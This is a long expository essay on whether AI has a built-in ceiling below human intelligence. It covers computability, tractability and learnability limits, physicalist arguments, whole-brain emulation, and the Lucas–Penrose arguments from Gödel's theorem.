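# Whether AI has built-in limits that keep it from surpassing human intelligence

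## The claim and the kinds of limit it could mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to computer systems that do tasks people need intelligence to do, such as translating a letter or planning a route, and to the attempt to build them. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have argued since the first computers about whether such systems have a built-in limit that keeps them from surpassing human intelligence. Some hold that human thought contains something no machine could reproduce. Others reply that the brain is also a physical system, and that there is no reason to think its abilities are the highest a machine could reach.

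The disputed claim is that AI has a ceiling, meaning a level of intellectual ability that no AI system could ever pass, whatever its design, training and computing power, and that this ceiling is no higher than the human level. On the strong version of the claim, AI cannot even reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as capable as humans across the range of intellectual tasks. A single program that could do the work of a competent accountant, a translator and a biologist would be a fair candidate for AGI. On a weaker version, AGI is possible but superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, is not. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it is superior only at chess. The dispute is about the whole range of intellectual tasks, or about some ability so central that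 a machine without it could not fairly count as having surpassed us. Both sides accept that machines beat people at single tasks.

### What the claim is not

A ceiling differs from a brake, which only slows AI down. Suppose that each doubling of a system's ability takes four times as much research as the doubling before. Progress would become very slow, but ability would keep growing as long as the research continued, and the system would eventually pass the human level. Shortages of chips, electricity or money are brakes unless someone can show that they are permanent.

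Doubts about one method are also easy to mistake for the claim. Fortune (2025) quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling up large language models, the neural networks that learn to predict text, would not be enough to produce human-level AI. It also reported that more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. According to The Decoder, 475 people took part, and the accompanying study listed weak long-term planning, no continuous learning and no structured memory of past episodes among the faults of current designs. Engineers could try to fix these faults, so they are not necessarily limits on AI as a whole.

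Laws and agreements might also hold AI back. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A treaty to pace development could in principle keep AI below the human level permanently, but that limit would come from people's decisions. The signatories also say they worry that capabilities may outrun human control, which people who believed AI had a low built-in limit would not fear.

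Other claims concern consciousness and understanding. In his 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who reads no Chinese sitting alone with a rulebook that pairs every note coming through the door with a fitting reply. People outside think the replies come from someone fluent in Chinese. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols does not amount to understanding them, and that a computer running a program therefore understands nothing either. Philosophers still dispute this, but the dispute hardly matters here, because Searle assumes from the start that the machine performs flawlessly. Someone who accepts his whole argument can still expect a machine to plan and invent better than any human. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) make the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments about catastrophic risk. They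 say those arguments depend on how capable a system is at useful tasks, whether or not it is conscious, and they suggest "supercapability" as the better word.

### Basic terms

An algorithm is a finite set of exact steps that a machine can carry out. One example is the addition taught in school, where you add the right-hand column, write down the last digit, carry the rest, and move left. In 1936 Alan Turing made the idea precise with the Turing machine, which has an endless tape of squares, a head that stands over one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies which symbol to write, which way to move, and which state comes next, given the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head. If the tape holds a number as a row of strokes, two rules are enough to add one to it. The head moves right if it is over a stroke, and if it is over a blank, it writes a stroke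 and stops. Alonzo Church reached an equivalent definition in the same year using a different method, and an ordinary computer with enough memory can compute exactly what a Turing machine can.

A task is computable if some algorithm can perform it, given unlimited time and memory. Checking whether a whole number is prime is computable, because an algorithm can try dividing it by every smaller number above 1. Turing proved that some well-defined tasks are not computable.

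A formal system is a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. A simple one has the string I as its only axiom and one rule, which lets you add two strokes to the end of any string already derived. Its theorems include III and IIIII but not II. Logicians use far richer systems for arithmetic, but a machine can still check every step of a derivation. Formalising a skill means stating it completely in explicit rules or equations.

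Many computable problems would take too long to solve in practice. A task is tractable if the time it takes does not explode as the problem grows. Sorting names is tractable because twice as many names take only a little more than twice the work. A harder task is finding a group of numbers that adds up to zero in a list of whole numbers. The obvious method tries every group, and a list of *n* numbers contains about 2ⁿ of them. At a billion groups a second, this would take about 37 years for 60 numbers and about 40 trillion years for 100. Faster methods exist, but nobody has found one that avoids explosive growth in the worst cases. Most computer scientists believe there is none, which would follow from the unproven conjecture that P ≠ NP.

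Finally, a skill is learnable if a system can acquire it from a feasible amount of data and computation. For example, a rule might sort people by whether they are taller than some unknown cut-off, with a thousand possible cut-offs. About 230 random examples are enough to be 99% sure of finding a rule that errs at most 5% of the time. By contrast, a table might assign yes or no, by coin toss, to each of the roughly one trillion strings of forty binary digits. A computer that stored the table could look up any answer at once, but a learner that had seen a million entries could only guess the rest.

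### Kinds of limit

Guerzhoy (2026) used this vocabulary in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* to sort arguments by what the sceptics deny. The taxonomy covers only language models and one task, producing language at a human level, but most of it applies to AI in general.

Some sceptics hold that the task is uncomputable. Guerzhoy includes in this group the physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, which concerns truths that a formal system cannot prove. Others hold that the task is computable but intractable. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for instance, argued that human thought requires solving the "frame problem", roughly the problem of working out what an action leaves unchanged. That problem is intractable in its general form. Guerzhoy separates flat assertions of either kind, which need a proof, from claims that the task *may* be out of reach, which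 are conjectures. Fodor's argument is a conjecture, because nobody maintains that humans always solve the frame problem exactly.

In an argument from unlearnability, a workable program exists, but a language model could not arrive at it from any feasible amount of data. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published what they presented as a proof of this in 2024. Guerzhoy objects that they proved only that some functions are unlearnable and did not show that human-level language is one of them.

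Sceptics who deny representation go further and hold that no setting of the model's internal numbers would let it perform the task. Guerzhoy reads "stochastic parrots", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021, as a claim of this kind that likens language models to *n*-gram models. An *n*-gram model picks each word based on a fixed number of words before it, so it cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length. The last kind Guerzhoy lists is the category error, the claim that human language is not a computational process, so it makes no sense to expect a computer to perform it. Bender and Alexander Koller argued along these lines in 2020 that training on the form of language alone cannot, even in principle, teach meaning. Like Searle's conclusion, this implies a limit on what a machine can *do* only with the added premise that good performance requires meaning.

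Bender and Koller did add something close to that premise, and made a prediction from it. They held that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could not complete the phrase "Three plus five equals", and that probably no model that learned from text alone could. Its successor GPT-3 managed such sums within the year. The failed prediction illustrates the risk of inferring a permanent limit from a present failure, though it does not by itself refute a theory of meaning. Guerzhoy classes the prediction as a claim about learnability, and reports that surprisingly many sceptical arguments are also about learnability once one looks past their wording.

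That finding matters for any claim that AI as a whole has a ceiling, because what a system can learn depends on how much data it gets and on its inductive bias, the built-in preferences that lead it to favour some patterns over others. A limit on one learner does not necessarily apply to another. Arguments about what a system can represent generalise even less. If a skill is computable, some program can perform it, so a proof that one architecture cannot represent the skill shows only that a different architecture is needed.

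Guerzhoy's scheme leaves out two kinds of limit. One is a limit on self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Many people expect AI to far surpass humans this way, but the gains might shrink with each round, or a system might decline to start. Bales and colleagues cite Peter Salib's argument that an AI unable to control the goals of its improved successor may see self-improvement as a risk to avoid. Such a limit would not by itself keep AI below the human level, since human engineers could continue to improve it.

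Other limits apply to every mind. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects dozens of impossibility results, from Gödel's and Turing's theorems to a proof that nothing inside the universe can model the universe completely. Brcic and Yampolskiy assume from the start that intelligent behaviour is computable, so their catalogue can't be used as evidence that people do something computers cannot, although other writers often cite the same theorems for that claim.

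### The human-relative test

A limit keeps AI below human intelligence only if it doesn't also apply to humans. Turing's best-known result illustrates this human-relative test.

No algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. If such an algorithm, *H*, existed, one could write a program *D* that takes the text of any program, uses *H* to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite, looping forever if *H* outputs "halts" and halting if *H* outputs "runs forever". When *D* is given its own text, it therefore halts if *H* outputs "runs forever" and runs forever if *H* outputs "halts". *H* is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

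Turing's theorem sets a real limit on machines, but it implies human superiority only with the extra premise that humans decide every case correctly, and nobody has shown that. People can often see when a short program is stuck, but so can software. A harder case is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts at the first that is not the sum of two primes. For more than 250 years after Christian Goldbach raised the underlying question in 1742, no mathematician could say whether that program would halt. No finite run of human successes could establish the premise, because a machine can store the right answers for any finite list of programs.

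So the halting problem fails the test. It does not follow that AI will surpass humans, only that this theorem alone is no obstacle.

Guerzhoy makes a related argument against sceptics who call the production of organisms like humans intractable. If humans are physical organisms produced by a physical process, these sceptics must accept either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth. The argument doesn't apply to someone who denies that minds are physical. It also leaves open how much time and how many resources the process would need, since evolution took several billion years and a whole planet.

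### From Lovelace to Turing

The debate goes back at least to 1843, when Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Guerzhoy tentatively classes this as a claim of uncomputability, but it reads at least as naturally as a claim that programmers can put into a machine only what they already know. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing answered that machines often surprised him and that one might build a machine that learns. Lovelace's was one of nine objections he listed. A few, such as the theological objection and the one from extrasensory perception, have mostly vanished from the discussion. People still argue that machines lack consciousness, that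 no set of rules covers everything a person might have to do, that a machine with discrete states cannot copy a continuous nervous system, and that theorems like Gödel's show mathematicians can do things no machine can. Turing in effect applied the human-relative test to this last objection, replying that the limits of machines had been proved, whereas the human intellect's freedom from such limits had only been asserted.

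### How many AI researchers hold the claim

In the newest survey, held between 1 and 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Only four of them (3.9%) answered that AGI cannot be achieved, while 22.3% answered that it already exists, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. Three people thought that AI would never improve itself recursively. The sample is small, and even if it were perfectly random, four answers out of 103 would be consistent with a true share from about 1.5% to 10%. The question also concerned AGI, which Cybernews defined as matching a well-trained human, so a person could believe AGI is achievable and still think superintelligence is not.

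Doubt about present methods is far more common. Just over half of the same respondents thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* puts the figure for superintelligence at 69.6%. Someone who thinks a breakthrough is necessary may still think it is possible.

Older and larger surveys give similar results, though none is conclusive. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 51% of researchers in one survey thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. That 24% should include anyone who thinks AGI is impossible, along with people who only think it might not happen. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply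 than humans by 2042. Respondents in 2016 had said 2061. Machines that reached this milestone would have surpassed humans, at least in tasks, so the forecast is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief in a ceiling.

However, the same researchers gave 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this sensitivity to wording as a general weakness of such surveys, along with the risk that they over-represent people who are optimistic about their own field. Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and it chose them from authors at six AI conferences and journals, where the philosophers and logicians who argue that AI has a built-in limit seldom publish.

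## The case that nothing in principle stands in the way

The main argument against a ceiling starts from the fact that human intelligence already exists in a physical object, the brain. It has three premises and two conclusions:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. A universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy.
3. So a suitably programmed computer could do any intellectual task that a human brain can do.
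4. Nothing makes the human brain the best possible design for such tasks.
5. So nothing in principle prevents a computer from surpassing human intelligence.

Someone who believes in an immaterial soul will reject premise 1, but few participants in the dispute do. Even Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who hold that AGI is mathematically impossible, accept it. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they describe their view as a version of strict materialism.

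Simulating an intellectual task produces a real result, unlike simulating a storm, which leaves everything dry and may make the step to 3 look suspicious. A simulated addition gives the actual sum, and a simulated chess player's move can be played on a real board. Whether the simulation would also be conscious is a separate question. The serious disagreement is about premise 2 and how much follows from it.

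### From rote calculation to physics

The Church-Turing thesis, which writers often use to support premise 2, is the different claim that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes an effective method as, in short, an algorithm that always finishes and that a person could in principle follow with only paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. Turing was thinking of the clerks, then called "computers", who did such calculations for a living.

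So the thesis covers what a clerk can work out by rote and implies nothing about what happens in her brain when she has an idea. John Searle missed this difference in 1992, when he cited Church's thesis to show that a computer could trivially simulate the brain. *Computation and the Brain* likewise refers to the thesis in suggesting that brains are formally equivalent to Turing machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the arguments Church and Turing gave for their thesis don't support claims about simulating physical systems.

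Premise 2 depends on a claim by the physicist David Deutsch. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every physical system that could actually exist in finite form. "Perfectly" means that some program can turn the computer into a black box that gives the same results as the system, with the same probabilities, however an experimenter prepares the inputs and whatever she measures.

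An ordinary Turing machine can't meet this standard in classical physics. A pendulum's angle can take any value in a continuous range, but the finite inputs that could be written on a tape form a list, and no list contains every value in such a range. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, which roughly means a finite number of distinguishable states. He left open whether all finite systems in nature are like this. The theory of black holes suggests that they are, because it limits the number of states inside any closed surface. For a sphere with a radius of ten centimetres, which could easily hold a brain, his formula allows so many states that specifying one would take about 10⁶⁸ binary digits. That number is finite, as the principle requires, but far larger than any computer could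 store.

The case for AI doesn't need perfect simulation. In *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland and Shagrir (2019) state a thesis close to premise 2, that an ordinary Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. They also consider a stronger thesis, that a Turing machine can calculate every aspect of any physical system's behaviour. They know of "not a shred of evidence" that even the stronger thesis is false in the actual universe, but they think it premature to call it true.

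There are several possible theoretical counterexamples. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying a familiar equation could develop uncomputably from computable starting conditions, though nobody knows whether those conditions can occur. In 2015 Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every material in a certain idealised family, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. Their proof challenges only the stronger thesis, because a computer might simulate each of these materials to any desired accuracy without being able to answer every question about them, just as one can run a program step by step without knowing whether it will halt.

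An uncomputable process in nature would support scepticism about AI only if it took place in the brain and contributed to thought, as Roger Penrose believes one does. Even then, it would limit only digital computers. Deutsch points out that if a physical system's behaviour depended on an uncomputable function, one could in principle use the system to compute that function. Engineers could then try to build the same process into a machine.

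### What neural networks can represent

A result about neural networks often appears alongside Deutsch's principle. George Cybenko, and independently Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved the universal approximation theorem in 1989. It concerns networks with one hidden layer, which compute

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b).

The network multiplies its inputs *x* by the weights *A*, adds the numbers *b*, applies a fixed function σ to each result, and takes a weighted sum of the outputs using the weights *C*. If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error ε above zero, some network of this form stays within ε of *f* everywhere on that set.

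Suppose *f* is x² for inputs between 0 and 1, and σ is a steep curve that climbs from 0 to 1 almost at once. Each hidden unit then contributes one step, and its weights set the step's position and height. About fifty steps, most of them 0.02 high, follow x² to within roughly 0.01. A smaller error requires more steps. A polynomial σ would not work in general. If σ were a cubic, for example, the network's output would never be more than a cubic, however many units it had.

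Landgrebe and Smith accept that the theorem shows "representational capacity is not the bottleneck", but they name three things it leaves open.

One question is whether training will find the right network. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and some functions, such as a long table of coin tosses, can be represented but not learned. Guerzhoy makes a similar point about Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack world models, meaning internal models of how the world works. A large enough network could in principle represent a world model, so Guerzhoy thinks the real question is whether it can learn one from text.

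The theorem also covers only a bounded set of inputs, whereas the world keeps producing new situations. The fifty-step network outputs about 1 when *x* is 2, although the right answer is 4. This is a fair warning about training, because a new situation may fall in a part of the range that the training data never reached. It is less clearly an objection to what networks can represent, since a brain's inputs are also bounded by how fast nerve fibres can fire and how long a life lasts.

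Finally, the theorem applies only to a fixed function, and Landgrebe and Smith doubt that intelligent behaviour is one. A person may answer the same question differently on Monday and Friday. But if the input includes everything that has happened to her in between, the two answers no longer conflict. If physical law fixes the probability of each response given her state and surroundings, there is a fixed function to approximate, though it is enormous and the theorem doesn't help in learning it.

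### Evolution as a precedent

Natural selection produced the human brain by accumulating small inherited variations that helped organisms leave descendants, without foresight or any theory of thought. So a mind can come into being without anyone first understanding how minds work. Engineers can also use blind search, and they can add foresight by choosing what to select for and discarding hopeless designs early.

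However, evolution worked with living tissue, so its success shows only that a physical process can produce human intelligence. The conclusion that a program could have that intelligence as well also requires premise 2.

Guerzhoy notes that human intelligence might be an exponentially unlikely outcome that we observe because of a selection effect. Suppose an intelligent species has a one in 10²⁰ chance of arising on each suitable planet, and there are 10²² such planets. About a hundred of them will have intelligent inhabitants, all of whom will find that evolution succeeded on their planet. Our own history is therefore little evidence of how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence.

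Other animals provide some independent evidence that the early steps towards intelligence were not a fluke. Octopuses solve puzzles, although their last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. There is no such evidence for the last steps, which as far as we know happened only once. Guerzhoy finds it more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in an exponentially unlikely event. In any case, a single success is enough to prove that human intelligence is physically possible, so the selection effect bears only on how hard it would be to repeat evolution's search.

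### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation would use what evolution produced without repeating the search. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines it as building a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report uses "simulation" more narrowly than premise 2 does, to mean a model that matches the brain's outputs without necessarily working the same way. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation in this sense. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the person's brain would recall the memory or report that it had none.

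The work has three stages. Researchers first record the activity of neurons while the animal is alive. After it dies, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices under an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron and its connections. They then build a model from this map, adjust it until it reproduces the recorded activity, and test it on recordings they held back or by letting it control a simulated body. They can do all of this without a theory of thought, as long as they can measure the brain in enough detail.

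According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody yet knows which details of the brain a faithful emulation must reproduce, and the candidates include particular proteins, the glial cells that surround neurons, and the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave. Nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species.

Mapping has advanced faster. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the roundworm *C. elegans* to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, new methods could map the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost around $120 billion,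 though nobody has yet shown that this rate is achievable even for the mouse. The essay calls a running emulation of a human brain likely within a few decades.

Working models are at an earlier stage. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported in September 2026 that Google had mapped the entire central nervous system of a male fruit fly, which has more than 166,000 neurons. In March the company Eon Systems said it had connected a model of over 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had released the brain model, which came from earlier published work, but not the new part that connects it to the body.

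Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a human brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a biophysically detailed model of the mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, run on the Fugaku supercomputer. A German team has shown that the JUPITER supercomputer can run a much simpler network with as many neurons (20 billion) and connections (100 trillion) as the human cortex. In Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, physicist Thomas Nowotny says that a simulation the size of a brain is still not a simulation of the brain. Researchers lack data about how real neurons connect and behave, and the argument from physics is no basis for predicting when they will have it.

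### Landgrebe and Smith's replies

Landgrebe and Smith make three replies to the physicalist argument. They first point out that Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. They add that modern physics doesn't support it, because physical models are incomplete and mostly fit artificial or idealised settings.

The principle is unproved, and Deutsch presents it as an empirical claim, so premise 2 is less than certain. But Landgrebe and Smith defend the much stronger claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI, and the lack of a proof of the principle doesn't establish that. Incomplete models are also weak evidence for their claim. Physicists can't write down the equations for a cell, but that doesn't suggest the cell does anything uncomputable.

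A more substantial reply from Landgrebe and Smith is that Deutsch's principle guarantees a simulation only if one already has the equations and the starting state. For a brain, they say, this means the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a description or could measure one. Landgrebe and Smith say explicitly that they don't regard the dynamics as uncomputable once known. So they accept, at least for the sake of argument, that simulation is possible in principle, but deny that anyone could ever obtain the model. If they were right about that, there would still be a ceiling, whether or not it counted as one in principle.

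This seems correct as an objection to copying every particle, but emulation works at a coarser level. The cortex-sized network on JUPITER has about 10¹⁴ connections, a trillion times fewer than the particles in Landgrebe and Smith's count. There is good reason to think some coarser level will do. Molecules in a warm brain constantly collide and change places, which would destroy within a second any ability that depended on the exact state of every particle. Yet a person can still do arithmetic, even after a cup of coffee or with a mild fever.

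Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligence needs the whole system to function, citing the effects of psychoactive substances and neurological disease. These cases show that chemistry matters, so a wiring diagram alone may not be enough, but they don't show that every particle matters. The starting state is also less of a problem than it looks, because an emulation only needs to be as capable as the person it models, not to predict what that person will say on a given day. A model that started from a slightly different state might still be that capable.

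Their last reply is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. It would reproduce a single course of events in a non-ergodic system, one in which a single long history need not reflect the average over all possible histories. This reply fails the human-relative test because people have no predictive model of an open world either. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say the human brain can respond adequately to such processes without preparation. A simulation in Deutsch's sense matches the original for every input, including inputs the original never met, whereas a recording reproduces only one course of events. An exact copy of a brain, connected to cameras and microphones, would therefore cope with surprises as well as the brain does.

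AGI is a matter of what a system can do, so AI would not have to copy a brain to achieve it, though all this assumes that it would. A pocket calculator adds without modeling an accountant's neurons, and a proof is valid whether or not a human mathematician would have found it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models compute mostly correct syntax, though nobody gave those models the equations of a speaker's brain. The 10²⁶ particles are therefore an obstacle only to building AGI by copying a brain. Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI is broader, and includes the claim that models learned from data will fail as the world changes.

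The argument from physics is weaker for AI that doesn't copy the brain. The brain is the only system known to have human-level intelligence, so the argument guarantees success only to someone who reproduces whatever matters in it. It doesn't guarantee that training a network on text will succeed, and it provides no method for finding a design that works.

### Whether the human design is the best possible

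Premises 1 and 2 support at most the conclusion that AI can equal humans. The conclusion that it can surpass them depends on premise 4, and the arguments for that premise show only that it is plausible. Natural selection favored brains that helped their owners leave descendants, under constraints that computers don't share. A baby's head must fit through the birth canal, and an adult brain has to run on about 20 watts. It would be a strange coincidence if the human brain were also the best possible design for topology or tax law, which our ancestors never had to think about. People also differ widely in mathematical ability, so the average human level is clearly not a limit, and it would be odd if the most able person born so far had reached one.

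These arguments do not prove that AI can surpass human intelligence, because the lack of a known reason for a ceiling at the human level does not rule one out. A perfect emulation of a competent accountant would be only as competent as the original. Faster hardware would let it finish more work in a day, but people disagree about whether that would make it more intelligent. To surpass humans in any way other than speed, an AI would need a better design than the brain's. Premise 4 gives a reason to expect that such designs exist but does not describe one.

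## Gödel's theorem and human mathematical insight

The argument from physics fails if the human mind can do something that no algorithm can. The best-known attempt to prove that the mind can do this starts from a theorem about arithmetic that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The philosopher John Lucas, and later Roger Penrose, argued from the theorem that for any computer there is a mathematical truth that people can see but the computer cannot prove. Most logicians reject their argument, though explaining where it goes wrong takes some care.

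### The incompleteness theorems

Gödel's first theorem shows that for every consistent formal system F strong enough for simple arithmetic, there is an arithmetical sentence G that is true but has no proof in F. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Peano arithmetic is a standard example of such a system. Its axioms describe zero, counting, addition and multiplication, and allow proof by induction.

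To construct G, Gödel first gave every formula and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores a letter as a string of digits. Because checking a proof is mechanical, a formula in F can use addition and multiplication to express the relation "number *p* codes a proof of sentence number *s*." Another formula can therefore express that a particular sentence has no proof.

He then made a sentence refer to itself. Some formulas contain a blank, as "*x* is even" does, and turn into sentences when someone fills the blank with a number. One of them is:

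*No number codes a proof of the sentence that results from filling the blank in formula number x with x.*

This formula has a code number too. Suppose it is 5,000, though the real number would be astronomically large. Filling the blank with 5,000 gives G:

*No number codes a proof of the sentence that results from filling the blank in formula number 5,000 with 5,000.*

The sentence that results from this filling is G itself. So G is true exactly if F cannot prove G.

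Suppose F proved G. Some number would code that proof, and F could verify this by calculation. F would then also prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, then, it cannot prove G, and G is true. To show that F cannot prove the negation of G either, Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser later showed that consistency is enough if a different sentence is used in place of G.

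G is an ordinary mathematical statement. Krajewski (2020) points out in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* that, thanks to later work in number theory, G can be restated as the claim that a particular equation has no whole-number solutions.

Gödel's second theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, follows from the first. The reasoning from "F is consistent" to "G is true" is elementary enough for F to carry out. If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which the first theorem shows a consistent F cannot do.

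### The arguments of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine follows a finite set of rules, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. A machine equivalent to the human mind would have to be consistent and capable of simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, such a machine cannot produce F's Gödel sentence as true.
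4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
5. So the person can do something the machine cannot, and no machine is equivalent to the mind.

An engineer could add the machine's Gödel sentence to it as a new axiom, but the improved machine would have a new Gödel sentence. She could also program the machine to keep adding such sentences indefinitely. Lucas replies that even an infinite series of additions has to come from some finite rule, and the system that includes the rule also has a Gödel sentence.

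Lucas aimed to show that minds differ from machines, not that machines are less able overall. A single difference is enough for that. He allowed that machines might outdo us in nearly all respects, and he called the question they cannot answer niggling, even trivial. An AI that surpassed people at everything except recognising its own Gödel sentence would still be a superintelligence, since the definition requires superiority only in virtually all domains. Lucas also accepted that someone might one day build a system complex enough to answer its own Gödel question. He would have called it a mind rather than a machine, so even on his view engineers might create something with a person's abilities.

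Penrose gave a similar argument in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*, using Turing's theorem about halting. Suppose mathematicians establish that particular computations never halt by relying on an algorithm that is sound, meaning that it yields only truths. One can then use the algorithm's text to construct a computation that never halts, although the algorithm cannot establish this. Mathematicians who knew the algorithm and knew that it was sound would see that the computation never halts, so the algorithm could not be their whole method.

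Penrose concluded in his second book on the subject, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm". This leaves open the possibility that they use an algorithm they do not know or cannot recognise as sound. He had already argued against this possibility in 1989, saying that mathematicians do not follow obscure rules, because they can break every proof down into simple and obvious steps. But the steps of a finished proof can be obvious even if the brain process that found it is too complicated for anyone to describe.

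### What a human can prove

Step 4 of Lucas's argument claims too much, because Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true *if F is consistent*. Stern notes in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that F proves this conditional too, so at this stage the person has no advantage over the machine. She gains one only if she also knows that F is consistent.

Most mathematicians are confident they know that a system like Peano arithmetic is consistent, because its axioms seem plainly true. For other systems, consistency can be extremely hard to establish. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is equivalent to a statement that no whole number has a certain property, which a computer can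 check for any given number. If the hypothesis is false, some number has the property, Peano arithmetic can prove this by direct calculation, and the enlarged system contradicts itself. If it is true, the enlarged system contains only truths and is consistent. Finding out whether this system is consistent therefore requires finding out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, which nobody knew when Koellner wrote.

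Lucas or Penrose might say that an idealised mathematician with unlimited time could always work out whether a formal system is consistent. Koellner replies that someone who could recognise the consistency of every consistent system could settle every statement of the same form as the Riemann hypothesis. No algorithm can do that, so anyone who starts by assuming people have this ability has assumed the conclusion that minds can outdo algorithms.

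According to Krajewski, Lucas later described his argument as a game in which an opponent proposes a machine as equivalent to the mind and has to vouch for its consistency. Lucas then asks whether the machine would assert its own Gödel sentence. If it would, it is inconsistent and no model of a mind. If it would not, it is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and Lucas can assert the sentence himself. Krajewski objects that the opponent may not know the answer, that someone could ask Lucas the same question about himself, and that a computer could play Lucas's part. A program can routinely write out a machine's Gödel sentence from its code.

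Krajewski also shows that any fixed method of this kind leads to contradiction. Suppose Lucas has a definite rule that takes the code of any consistent machine and supplies an arithmetical sentence that the machine does not produce. Some machine M can run the rule on every possible code and produce all the sentences it supplies. If M were consistent, the rule would supply a sentence that M does not produce, which is impossible because M produces them all. So M is inconsistent, and so is anyone who asserts everything the rule supplies. The rule fails because it also responds to some inconsistent machines, and no algorithm can always tell these from the consistent ones. Lucas could reply that his own responses follow no algorithm, but that would assume what he set out to prove.

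### Human error

The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem would then not apply to us, because it concerns only consistent systems.

Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are like the occasional malfunctions of a machine. He argued that people try to remove a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent system would let them assert anything. This is a fair description of how people behave, but an inconsistency can go unnoticed for a long time. Lucas himself mentions intuitive set theory, which mathematicians found natural but which turned out to be contradictory. Krajewski compares a hidden inconsistency to a bug in a large program that causes no trouble in ordinary use.

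In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) concedes that individual mathematicians make mistakes but says he is concerned with what mathematicians can perceive in principle. He argues that errors can be corrected, that there is an ideal standard of proof to measure them against, and that most of science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound.

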